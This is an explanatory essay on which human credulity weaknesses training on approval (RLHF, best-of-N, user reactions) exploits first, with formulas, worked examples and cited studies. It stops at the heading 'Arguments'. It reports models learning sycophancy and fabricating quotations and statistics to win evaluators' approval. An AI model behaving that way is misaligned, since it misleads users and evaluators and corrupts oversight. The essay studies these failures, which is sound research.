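# Which human credulity weaknesses training on approval exploits first

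## How approval becomes a training signal

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, which teaches it to continue a text but not to answer a question. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model fresh from this stage was asked to complete a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to write about online gambling, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of two terms, then stopped.

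Developers call this further training post-training, and much of it involves showing people answers and moving the model towards the ones they favour. This works well for qualities that people recognize more easily than they can define, such as clarity or tact, but less well for truth, because a person may prefer a false answer to a true one. If people regularly prefer certain kinds of falsehood, training on approval will make those kinds more common. Which kinds become more common first depends partly on the training procedure and partly on human judgement.

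### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator marks the better one. Many labelling forms also let the evaluator show how strongly they prefer it. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. However, developers often reduce these ratings to a win or loss before using them, which removes the difference between a hesitant choice and a certain one.

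People cannot keep pace with the number of answers that training requires, so developers fit a reward model to the recorded choices: a language model modified to output a number in place of text. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(evaluators prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

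When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that evaluators will choose each one half the time. If one answer scores a point higher, the predicted share choosing it is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the evaluators' recorded choices as probable as possible under its scores, so the truth of an answer affects its score only to the extent that it influenced those choices.

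The developer then trains the original model against the reward model. The model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal outcome as

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(β × score)

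where ∝ means "in proportion to" and β stands for the optimization pressure. Take two answers to the same prompt whose scores differ by one point. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds of the better-scoring answer against its rival by about 11%. At β = 3 it multiplies them by twenty. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula makes one thing plain: pressure of this kind reweights answers that the base policy could already have given.

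RLHF is now one of several components of post-training. For mathematics and code, developers increasingly replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer, a method Lambert calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Confident prose does not affect whether code passes unit tests. Approval matters most where no such check exists, as with advice, explanation and questions whose answers take a long time to confirm.

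### Best-of-N selection and thumbs-up data

A developer can also use a reward model without training anything. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. In one of Lambert's worked examples, four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first is chosen. Like β in RLHF, N controls how far the output moves towards the extreme of what the reward model scores highly, and a larger N moves it further. If the developer then trains the model on the chosen answers, the procedure is called rejection sampling, and successful versions have generated 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

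Users of a deployed chatbot give a less informative kind of approval when they tap a thumb or a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a training signal from the heart reactions users left on replies from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers assembled a million examples, oversampled the hearts until they made up a tenth of the data, and trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. No user had compared two replies to the same message, so the data could not directly show whether a user had left a heart because of the reply or because they were in a good mood.

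The reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the measured change in the rate of hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style. They mixed it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, as is common practice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture behind ChatGPT and reports that an April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to it. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy) in check.

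### Correct, approved, high-scoring

An example in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how many different things "good" can mean when an evaluator judges an answer. The model was given a passage several thousand words long about open-access journals, which readers can use without paying, and asked whether redirecting funds to them would (A) improve publications overall or (B) bring publishers more money. The correct answer was A. Before RLHF, the model argued for B in loose generalities. After RLHF, it still argued for B but added what looked like quotations from economic studies, which said open access would add 1.7 billion dollars a year to the British economy and 16 billion to the American one. Wen and colleagues class this as fabricated evidence. Even genuine figures would not have settled the question, since they concern national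 economies and not publishers' income. The evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

The developer wants correct answers. In this dataset, three to five people determined the right choice by reading without a time limit, and the answer is wrong by their standard. Approval comes from one person judging under ordinary working conditions, here with the passage available and a three-minute limit, and that person would accept the answer. The reward model's score is a prediction of approval, and only this score, not correctness or approval itself, acts on the model during training. One reward model in the study received the question, the two options and the answer with its argument, but not the passage, so it could not check the quotation against its source when scoring an answer like this one.

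Any of these quantities can change without the others. In the experiment as a whole, RLHF raised approval while correctness barely changed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly on the same kind of question, correctness rose, but the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often recorded that they were unsure. The score can also diverge from what people do. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report on fifteen successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chat characters. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but a measure of how much active users engaged with the characters fell by 2.9%.

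A credulity weakness is a feature of text that makes evaluators more likely to approve a false answer over a true one. In the open-access answer, the likely feature is the display of quotations and figures. Other things can distort training without meeting this definition. A fondness for emojis doesn't count if it helps true and false answers equally, and neither does a quirk specific to the reward model. For example, Nie and colleagues found that models trained on user reactions could take a shortcut and score the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image requests, because the proportion of positive reactions differed between types. Evidence of a credulity weakness has to come from comparing a true answer with a false one. A preference for one false answer over another proves little, because, as Lambert notes, the preferred answer in such data is often better than the alternative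 without being correct.

### Believing, sharing and approving

Much of the research on credulity is based on people deciding whether a statement is true or whether to repeat it. A reader who believes the open-access claim, that publishers would gain, may still find it too dull to repeat, and people repeat startling rumours that they half doubt. Approving an answer differs from both believing and repeating it, because an evaluator marks it above an alternative, on a form that a third party designed, and can do that without forming any view on the claim.

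How closely approval follows belief depends on what people are asked to judge. Wen and colleagues asked whether the answer was correct and paid double for a right judgement, so approval in their study is close to belief. Nie and colleagues had annotators rank replies by how engaging they were, which is further from belief. The hearts users gave replies from Meta's assistant are further still. A reply containing the word "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to receive one, even though a goodbye makes no claim to believe or doubt.

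Experiments on belief therefore apply most directly to evaluators who are asked to judge accuracy, and less to users who tap a heart. Data on sharing are even less direct evidence, because people who share a claim think of an audience, while an evaluator only has to be satisfied. A feature that makes people both believe a claim and repeat it is a better candidate for a credulity weakness than a feature that does only one of these, but its effect on approval still has to be tested.

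### Who does the judging

Paid annotators follow written instructions and work under time limits. What they can check depends on what the developer gives them. In Wen and colleagues' study, the question-answering evaluators had the source passage, and the programmers had ten minutes and a tool for running the code on their own tests. In a pilot, the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Annotators stand to gain their fee and the next contract, so without further measures a quick, plausible judgement can earn them as much as a careful one. Wen and colleagues paid a bonus for correct judgements and kept only 35 of the 45 people they had first hired for question-answering, dropping, among others, those who agreed blindly with the model. But an annotator has no personal stake in being told that open access enriches publishers.

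Users who judge answers to their own questions know their circumstances better than any annotator could, but they usually asked because they did not know the answer, so they may struggle to spot a false one. They benefit from a correct answer only later, when they act on it, whereas reassurance or praise feels good immediately. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April 2025 update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The timing of a reaction also matters. Nie and colleagues observed that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, and often skip it when the model asks a clarifying question. Partly for these reasons, the researchers judged such signals unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning and used them only to help rank candidates in rejection sampling.

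Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers than when an independent evaluator judges them. An evaluator who shares a misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it, and the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to share it. The argument is plausible but unproven. Lambert lists whether the person who asks should also be the judge among the field's open questions.

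AI judges, general language models that a developer prompts to grade answers, have no pay or self-image at stake. They are cheap, and since roughly GPT-4 they have been consistent enough for wide use. But an AI judge can check an answer only against information it already encodes or the developer supplies. Without the passage on open access, it would be no better than the reward model at catching an invented quotation. It has usually also gone through post-training on human preferences, so it may reproduce some of the weaknesses it seems to avoid. Lambert reports that in academic work, preference data from AI judges performs about as well as data from people, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

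### What "first" means

The falsehood that comes first is the one whose share of answers rises most, in percentage points, under light optimization pressure. It need not be the one that dominates under heavy pressure. Suppose that, out of every hundred answers the base policy gives to some prompt, 70 are correct, 20 wrongly agree with the user and 10 cite fabricated statistics. Suppose also that the reward model ranks them as follows. One of the fabrications is superbly convincing and scores highest of all. The 20 agreeing answers come next, then the 70 correct ones, and the other nine fabrications are so clumsy that they come last. Best-of-N selection then gives these shares:

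| Answers drawn (N) | Correct | Agrees with the user's error | Fabricated statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 62% | 36% | 3% |
| 16 | 2% | 83% | 15% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% |
| 300 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

(Rows may not sum to 100 because of rounding.)

Under light pressure, wrongly agreeing answers gain 16 points and fabrications lose 7, because most fabrications are bad. Under heavy pressure, the one brilliant fabrication replaces almost every other answer. Shapira and colleagues prove the corresponding result for RLHF. When β is small, the direction of change follows the reward gap, which is the average score of answers with a feature minus the average score of answers without it. When β is large, a few rare, extreme scorers can reverse that direction. A developer who inspects a lightly trained model may therefore see no sign of the falsehood that further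 training would bring out.

Han and colleagues varied the weight given to user approval in a live product, though they studied its effect on tone rather than truthfulness. They gave the heart-predicting reward model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside the other rewards. At 0.1, the assistant became more cheerful, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0%. At 0.3, that share reached 2.8%, and the researchers found conversations, absent at the lower weights, in which the assistant said goodbye turn after turn, whatever the user wrote.

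Commercial developers have their own reasons to keep the pressure light. After their twelfth version failed, Nie and colleagues decided that the reward model should rate a new version above its predecessor in no more than 65% of comparisons, and ideally in about 60%. An answer chosen as the better of two, by comparison, beats a fresh draw from the same model two times in three. The next three versions stayed within this limit, so by this rough measure each update applied less pressure than the second row of the table represents. Successive light updates can still add up to a lot of pressure, even if a team retrains the reward model on new data along the way.

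## Which falsehoods grow first in theory

Training on approval multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that depends only on its score. Shapira and colleagues use this to work out how much more or less common any feature of a model's answers becomes in training. They focus on agreement with a user's false belief, but the result applies equally to invented figures or needless warnings. Under light optimization pressure, the change depends on how common the feature already is and how much higher answers with it score than answers without it.

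### The covariance formula

Take one prompt, and a feature that an answer either has or lacks. Let g be 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for an answer without it, so that the average of g over the base policy's answers is the feature's share, p. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight

w = exp(β × score) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β × score) over the base policy's answers. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one, and it also means that w averages exactly 1. Before training, the feature's share was the average of g. After training, it is the average of g × w. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and since the average of w is 1, the change is simply

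change in share = Cov(g, w)

A feature therefore spreads when answers that have it tend to carry larger weights than answers that lack it, whether or not the feature caused the difference. If a model invents figures mostly in its longer answers, and the reward model scores longer answers higher, invented figures will spread even if they never impressed an evaluator.

When β is small, exp(β × score) is close to 1 + β × score, and the change in share is close to β × Cov(g, score). For a yes-or-no feature this covariance has a simple form. Let a be the average score of answers with the feature and b the average score of answers without it. The average of g × score is then pa, and the overall average score is pa + (1 − p)b. The covariance is pa − p(pa + (1 − p)b), which simplifies to p(1 − p)(a − b). Since a − b is the reward gap,

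change in share ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half the answers have the feature, and it is zero when none or all of them do. Only the product of β and the gap matters, so β has no natural unit. Doubling every score and halving β gives the same trained model.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose that when a user's prompt contains an error, a base policy agrees with the error in 30% of its answers. On a second set of prompts, 10% of its answers contain an invented detail, and on a third set, 2% warn of a danger that does not exist. The rarer falsehoods have larger reward gaps. To calculate the share of answers containing each falsehood under heavier pressure, suppose also that all answers with that type of falsehood receive one score and all answers without it receive another.

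| Feature | Base share | Reward gap | Approximate rise at β = 1 | Share at β = 5 | Share at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user's error | 30% | 0.5 | 10.5 points | 84% | 98.5% |
| Invented detail | 10% | 0.8 | 7.2 points | 86% | 99.7% |
| False alarm | 2% | 1.0 | 2.0 points | 75% | 99.8% |

Agreement grows most at first despite having the smallest reward gap, because it is much more common to begin with. The approximation is already rough at β = 1, where the exact rises are 11.4, 9.8 and 3.3 points, but it gives the correct order.

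The order changes later because training multiplies the odds of each feature by exp(β × gap), so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line as β grows. The base share sets where each line starts, and the gap sets its slope. Agreement starts highest but climbs most slowly, so the other falsehoods eventually overtake it. Invented detail becomes more common than agreement at β = 4.5, and false alarm becomes the most common at about β = 8.5. By then each falsehood appears in more than 96% of the relevant answers, so the final change of order makes little practical difference. Measured by the rise in percentage points, agreement loses its lead much sooner, before β reaches 1.7, partly because invented detail has more room to grow.

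### The same result for best-of-N

In best-of-N selection, an answer wins if none of the other draws beats it. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The other N − 1 draws all fall at or below it with probability U^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the winner, so selection multiplies the answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues obtain

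change in share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

The formula for RLHF assumes that training reaches its ideal outcome, whereas this one describes exactly what the procedure does, leaving aside tied scores.

With two draws, the change simplifies to p(1 − p)(2W − 1), where W is the probability that a random answer with the feature outscores a random answer without it. An error found in 30% of answers that wins 60% of these comparisons would gain 4.2 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is the same as before, but a win rate replaces the reward gap. Best-of-N depends only on how answers rank, while RLHF also depends on the margin between their scores, so the two methods can favour different falsehoods even with the same reward model.

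### From evaluators' choices to the reward gap

The reward model learns its scores from comparisons. To see which comparisons create a reward gap, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which only one answer has the feature. For each pair, they take the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that evaluators choose the answer with the feature. They average these over the mixed pairs the base policy would produce and call the result the mixed-pair bias statistic. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the evaluators correctly, this statistic equals the reward gap, because in that model the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two answers' scores.

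If every mixed pair in the worked example were equally lopsided, evaluators would choose the false answer 62% of the time at a gap of 0.5, 69% at 0.8, and 73% at 1.0. The most persuasive falsehood in the table would still lose more than a quarter of its comparisons.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without having a positive gap, because a heavy loss counts for more than a narrow win. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correct answer 60% of the time, while the tenth is so blatant that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed comparisons, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so light training makes agreement slightly rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen at any win rate below 100%.

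The statistic also depends on the prompt. Evaluators may favour answers that agree with the user, whether the user says a policy works or says it fails. A dataset that balances the two sides of an issue can therefore still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

Real choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. Evaluators might prefer answer B to D, D to C, and C to B, and no set of scores can reproduce such a circle. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer case with a circle like this, in which the statistic is about 0.32 but the learned reward gap is slightly negative. They also bound how far the gap can fall below the statistic. If the reward model's predicted percentages are wrong by two points on average, and every true and predicted percentage lies between 10 and 90, the shortfall is at most 0.22, so a statistic of 0.5 would still guarantee a gap in favour of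 the falsehood.

The size and even the direction of the bias vary with who is judging and the task. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points among users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. These figures are based on counts of wins, not log-odds, but they give reason not to treat a reward gap as a fixed fact about human nature.

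### What makes a falsehood spread early

The formula predicts faster growth for falsehoods that the base policy already produces often. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) gave 13 versions of open models, from before post-training to release, multiple-choice questions with inserted claims such as "I think the answer is B". All the base models already showed one form of sycophancy, deferring to such claims, and they deferred more to a professor's than to an unreliable person's. When the user merely objected after the model had answered, base models largely kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave way more often than its base.

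Given these starting shares, light pressure should increase deference to a claim in the prompt before it increases surrender to an objection. A large rise in surrender would first need another source, such as example conversations the model learns to imitate before any training on approval. But the starting shares are uncertain. Yao and colleagues mention another team's finding that small base models abandoned their answers about half the time when challenged without any argument.

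An average share can also mislead, because falsehoods grow on prompts where the base policy sometimes gives the false answer and sometimes doesn't. A model that always agrees with the user's error on 30% of prompts, and never on the rest, has the same average as the one in the worked example, but p(1 − p) is zero on every prompt, so training changes nothing. Shapira and colleagues accordingly expect little amplification where the base policy is confident in its own knowledge. The overall rise also depends on how many prompts invite each falsehood. If only one prompt in ten contains a user's error, the 10.5-point rise in the table amounts to about one point across all answers. If half of all prompts invite an invented detail, its 7.2-point rise amounts to 3.6 points, and invented detail ranks first overall.

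A falsehood gains more from appealing moderately to all evaluators than from appealing strongly to some of them, because the reward model learns from pooled choices. Suppose half the evaluators choose a false answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. Together they choose it 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.2. A falsehood that every evaluator chooses 65% of the time has a gap of 0.62, about three times as large.

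A modest amount of checking can remove most of a false answer's advantage, as long as the people who notice the error mark the answer down. Suppose evaluators choose a false answer 60% of the time when they miss the error and never when they notice it. If nobody notices, the gap in its favor is 0.41 in log-odds. If one evaluator in ten notices, the gap falls to 0.16. The falsehoods that grow early should be those already common where the model is unsure, mildly attractive to nearly everyone, and hard to catch under ordinary working conditions.

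### A parallel in evolutionary theory

Biologists use a formula of the same shape. The Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, writes it as

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait value, w is relative fitness (how fast a type multiplies compared with the average), Δz is the change in the trait between parents and offspring, and E is an average. According to *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022), the researcher Robertson independently identified the covariance part while working on dairy farming.

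If individuals either have a trait or lack it, and their offspring always inherit it unchanged, the second term is zero and the change in the trait's share is Cov(w, z). Replacing individuals with answers and relative fitness w with exp(β × score)/Z gives the formula for training. The second term is zero here too, because training changes how often the model gives an answer but not the answer's content.

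In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) rewrites the covariance as the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against that trait. He shows that standard methods for training neural networks share this structure. For a yes-or-no feature, the variance is p(1 − p), and the slope under light pressure is β × gap. If the variance is zero, selection achieves nothing, as in a herd of cattle that all have the same inherited trait, however valuable that trait is.

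The Price equation is an identity, true of any population whose frequencies change, so it cannot confirm any claim about evaluators, but it helps show where the theory of training might fail. In a real training run, the covariance still gives the change in share if w is each answer's actual growth. But that growth may no longer follow the score, because one update changes parameters the model uses for many answers, including answers to other prompts.

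### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory mainly on factual questions paired with a user's mistaken view. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer. One user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

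The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the accurate ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Whether agreement grows across the whole set also depends on the size of the score gaps and on how often the base policy already agrees on each prompt.

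The researchers next split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, and ran best-of-N selection with a different model. As N grew, agreeing answers became more common in the first group and rarer in the second. Over the full set of prompts, a version of that model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

This result is partly close to automatic, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners. It is more informative that a gap measured on answers one model wrote to order predicted how selection changed another model's own answers. The size of the gap is less certain, because the two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different verdicts. The researchers did not control for length or warmth, so a reward model that gave encouraging answers higher scores would have appeared to favour agreement.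 Some prompts were also odd tests of truthfulness, such as one in which the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

### How the prediction can fail

The theory assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that reaches its ideal outcome exactly. Even under these assumptions, the result for light pressure guarantees the prediction only up to some unspecified value of β.

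Beyond it, the best answers of each kind matter more than the average ones. If the scores within each group follow a bell curve, training changes the log-odds of a feature by

β × gap + (β²/2) × (variance of scores with the feature − variance without it)

The second part grows with the square of β, so a feature with widely scattered scores can become rarer at first and more common later, as the fabricated statistics did in the earlier best-of-N example. With a gap of −0.5 and a variance of 1, compared with 0.25 for other answers, the feature returns to its starting share at about β = 1.3 and rises above it as β increases further.

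Shapira and colleagues illustrate the opposite case, in which a common falsehood rises and then falls sharply. Every agreeing answer scores 1 and nearly every correction scores 0, but a few corrections score much higher. If agreement starts at 30% and one correction in a hundred scores 3, agreement climbs to 49% at β = 1, then falls to 39% at β = 2 and about 10% at β = 3, as the model learns to give the high-scoring corrections.

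*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as true quality plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are much less rare than under a bell curve, a model can achieve an enormous average score without becoming any better, while staying so close to the base policy that the penalty for leaving it offers no protection. An answer that the reward model overrates by a thousand points has to appear only once in a thousand times to raise the average by a point. The public reward models examined in the paper did not appear to have heavy-tailed errors. On 16,000 answers from a chat model, one reward model's scores were close to a bell curve. A deliberate search found text with higher scores, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that the penalty would have outweighed the gain. Heavy-tailed errors therefore seem a smaller concern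 for such reward models than ordinary differences in spread.

The gap may also be invisible in the preference data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers but no separate reward model. The model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards. Yet the preferred answers in the training pairs agreed with users no more than the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time. Someone reading the data would therefore have expected sycophancy to stay level or fall.

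The cause appears to be which model wrote the answers. In about half the data, a large model wrote every preferred answer and a small model wrote every rejected one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to users. Training on that half alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%.

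This does not refute the covariance formula, which takes the scores on each prompt as given. Also, a fixed rule or an AI judge, rather than people, picked the preferred answers. But the scores that training implies for one kind of prompt can depend on pairs about an unrelated subject, so counting agreeable answers in the training data may not reveal a reward gap. To check for one, a developer has to score true and false answers to the prompts in question, as Shapira and colleagues did.

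## The theory of how people screen what they are told

How fast a falsehood grows under light pressure depends partly on its reward gap, which depends on what evaluators accept and reject. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about how people decide what to accept. Most of them were thinking of human speakers, so their theories need some adjustment before they apply to people rating a machine's answers.

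### Why people check at all

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from a conflict of interest. A listener benefits from a message if it is true and relevant, but a speaker benefits if it has the effect they want, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers would mislead them whenever it benefited them, and listening would eventually do more harm than good. Listeners would then stop listening, and speakers would have no reason to talk. Since people communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that people calibrate their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average. Epistemic vigilance is their name for the mental checks that make this possible.

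People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others a great deal. People walking down a crowded street trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also keep track of where everyone is heading, mostly without noticing.

Some of the checks concern the source. A reliable speaker must be competent, meaning they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Both can vary with the situation. For example, Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Adjusting trust this finely takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the speaker.

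Other checks apply to the content, whoever the speaker is. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up some related beliefs, and Sperber and colleagues argue that the listener can use those same beliefs to spot contradictions with little extra effort. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You know that doctors train for many years, so you must either doubt Lucy or change your mind about Gil. This check uses only the beliefs that already came to mind, which is why it takes so little effort and also why it misses a lot.

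### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, developed these ideas into a general argument that people are not gullible, first in a 2017 review, *How Gullible Are We?*, and then in a 2020 book, *Not Born Yesterday*. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he describes plausibility checking as the most basic defence. People compare a message with what they already believe and tend to reject it if the two clash. A good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome that resistance. People judge a speaker's competence by what the speaker has had the chance to learn and by past performance, such as having fixed a friend's computer. They also consider incentives. People don't believe even a brother about his cards during a poker game, but they have more reason to trust him outside the game, where lying could damage the relationship.

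Experiments on advice are consistent with this cautious openness. When people estimate the length of the Nile and then hear another person's estimate, they move about a third of the way towards it on average. Most people are confident and wrong at first about short logic puzzles, but they readily change their minds once someone shows them the correct argument.

Mercier's strongest evidence is the poor record of mass persuasion. Advertisers and propagandists address people who suspect their motives, cannot judge their competence and will not sit through a long argument. He maintains that such audiences respond mainly according to whether the message fits what they already think. Attempts during the Korean War to convert prisoners to communism through beatings, hunger and hours of compulsory reading achieved almost nothing.

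False beliefs are still common, and Mercier has two main explanations. The first is that many of them are intuitive. About a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that had never heard of Galen, so the authority of ancient physicians like him can't be the main reason it lasted so long. The second is that people check many beliefs less carefully because a mistake would have few consequences. People who say that the CIA organized the September 11 attacks talk about it openly, as if they had nothing to fear from the CIA, whereas an employee who saw a boss shredding evidence of a crime would probably be frightened and keep quiet. Mercier calls beliefs like the one about the CIA reflective, meaning that people hold them sincerely but rarely act on them.

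He concludes that people more often reject true messages than accept false ones. Rejecting true messages can still distort training on approval. An evaluator who finds a true answer too surprising to believe will rate the false one above it, and the reward model will learn from that choice just as it would if the evaluator had believed the false answer.

### Belief as the starting point

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert holds that understanding a statement involves believing it, at least at first, and that doubting it takes a further step. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gilbert's team taught people supposed Hopi words with sentences such as "A Monishna is a star". After each sentence, a signal showed whether it was true or false, and on some trials the researchers distracted people while they were processing the signal. As the team had predicted, people later tended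 to remember the false sentences from those trials as true.

Sperber and colleagues reply that people had no reason to care about the correction, because nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared.

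Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, comes closer to Gilbert. His 2014 truth-default theory holds that people do not ordinarily consider that a speaker might be deceiving them. Something has to trigger the thought: an apparent motive, a shifty manner, a message that contradicts itself or known facts, or a warning from a third party. Levine thinks the default serves people well because most speakers are honest most of the time. People who uncover a lie usually do so afterwards, from evidence or a confession. Sperber and colleagues object to default trust in general, arguing that people could not recognize a trigger unless they were already watching for it. Levine's triggers closely resemble their checks, so much of the disagreement is about whether people check all the time.

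That question matters less for rating work, because much of that work resembles the Hopi experiment. A paid annotator has little personal interest in publishers' income or the meaning of "Monishna", and Sperber and colleagues themselves expect someone who has to guess about such a claim to guess that it is true. But annotators usually have instructions to look for errors, which should act as one of Levine's triggers.

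The theories seem to disagree about what happens when people can't pay full attention. Gilbert's distracted participants accepted falsehoods, whereas Mercier reports that tired or distracted people stop changing their minds. Both can be right if distracted people keep the opinions they already have and accept what they read when they have none. A hurried evaluator would then favour answers that match their opinions and accept claims on subjects they know nothing about.

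### Where deception succeeds

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are not simply gullible but argues that Mercier underrates deceivers. If people reject messages that clash with their views, they are also credulous towards messages that fit, and a deceiver can exploit that. One example comes from Mercier himself, who once gave twenty euros to a stranger who claimed to be a doctor without a wallet. Another is Samuel Thompson, who around 1850 greeted New Yorkers as if he knew them, asked whether they would trust him with their watches, and kept the watches. His victims had doubts, but voicing them would have been rude. An evaluator can mark down a chatbot without embarrassment, so a chatbot has less of this power over its audience than Thompson had.

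The review's other argument applies more directly to training on approval. It draws on the anthropologist Manvir Singh, who explains shamanism as practices that developed because they convinced observers. Shamans compete for clients, and the more impressive performances survive. Vigilant audiences do not end the deception and may make it more elaborate. Training on approval can work the same way, since an evaluator who rejects clumsy falsehoods raises the proportion of skilful ones.

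### Plausibility

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, separates two easily confused parts of vigilance. Sensitivity is how well a reader distinguishes sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how readily the reader trusts. Both affect whether a user gives a thumbs-up. But when an evaluator compares two answers from one model, a general distrust of machines counts equally against both, so the choice depends only on differences between the two texts. Distrust affects that choice only if it makes the evaluator check harder.

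This setting weakens the plausibility check less than any other, because the check requires no knowledge of the source or the outcome and hardly any time. But it compares an answer with the evaluator's beliefs rather than with the facts. Evaluators should therefore reject a falsehood that contradicts common knowledge, but prefer one that repeats a common misconception to the truth. On unfamiliar subjects, they may find nothing implausible in either answer.

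In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus describes asking ChatGPT in 2023 about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an obscure idea in the philosophy of science. It named Karl Popper as one of the three people the thesis is named after, which anyone can see is wrong from the name alone. Other replies credited the thesis to a James, a Rudner and a Douglas. Those would satisfy a reader who knew nothing more, even where they described the thesis incorrectly.

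Which misconceptions training reinforces depends on who judges the answers. A reward model trained on many annotators' choices should favour the errors that most of them share. Users have more varied beliefs, but they often state them in the prompt, so their choices share a preference for agreement. Plausibility checking therefore predicts early growth in popular misconceptions when independent annotators judge, and in sycophancy when users judge answers to their own questions. The second prediction is in line with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture. To test the mechanism, a researcher could pair surprising truths with intuitive falsehoods, then pair unsurprising truths with the same kind of falsehood. Judges should choose the falsehoods more often in the first set.

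### Arguments

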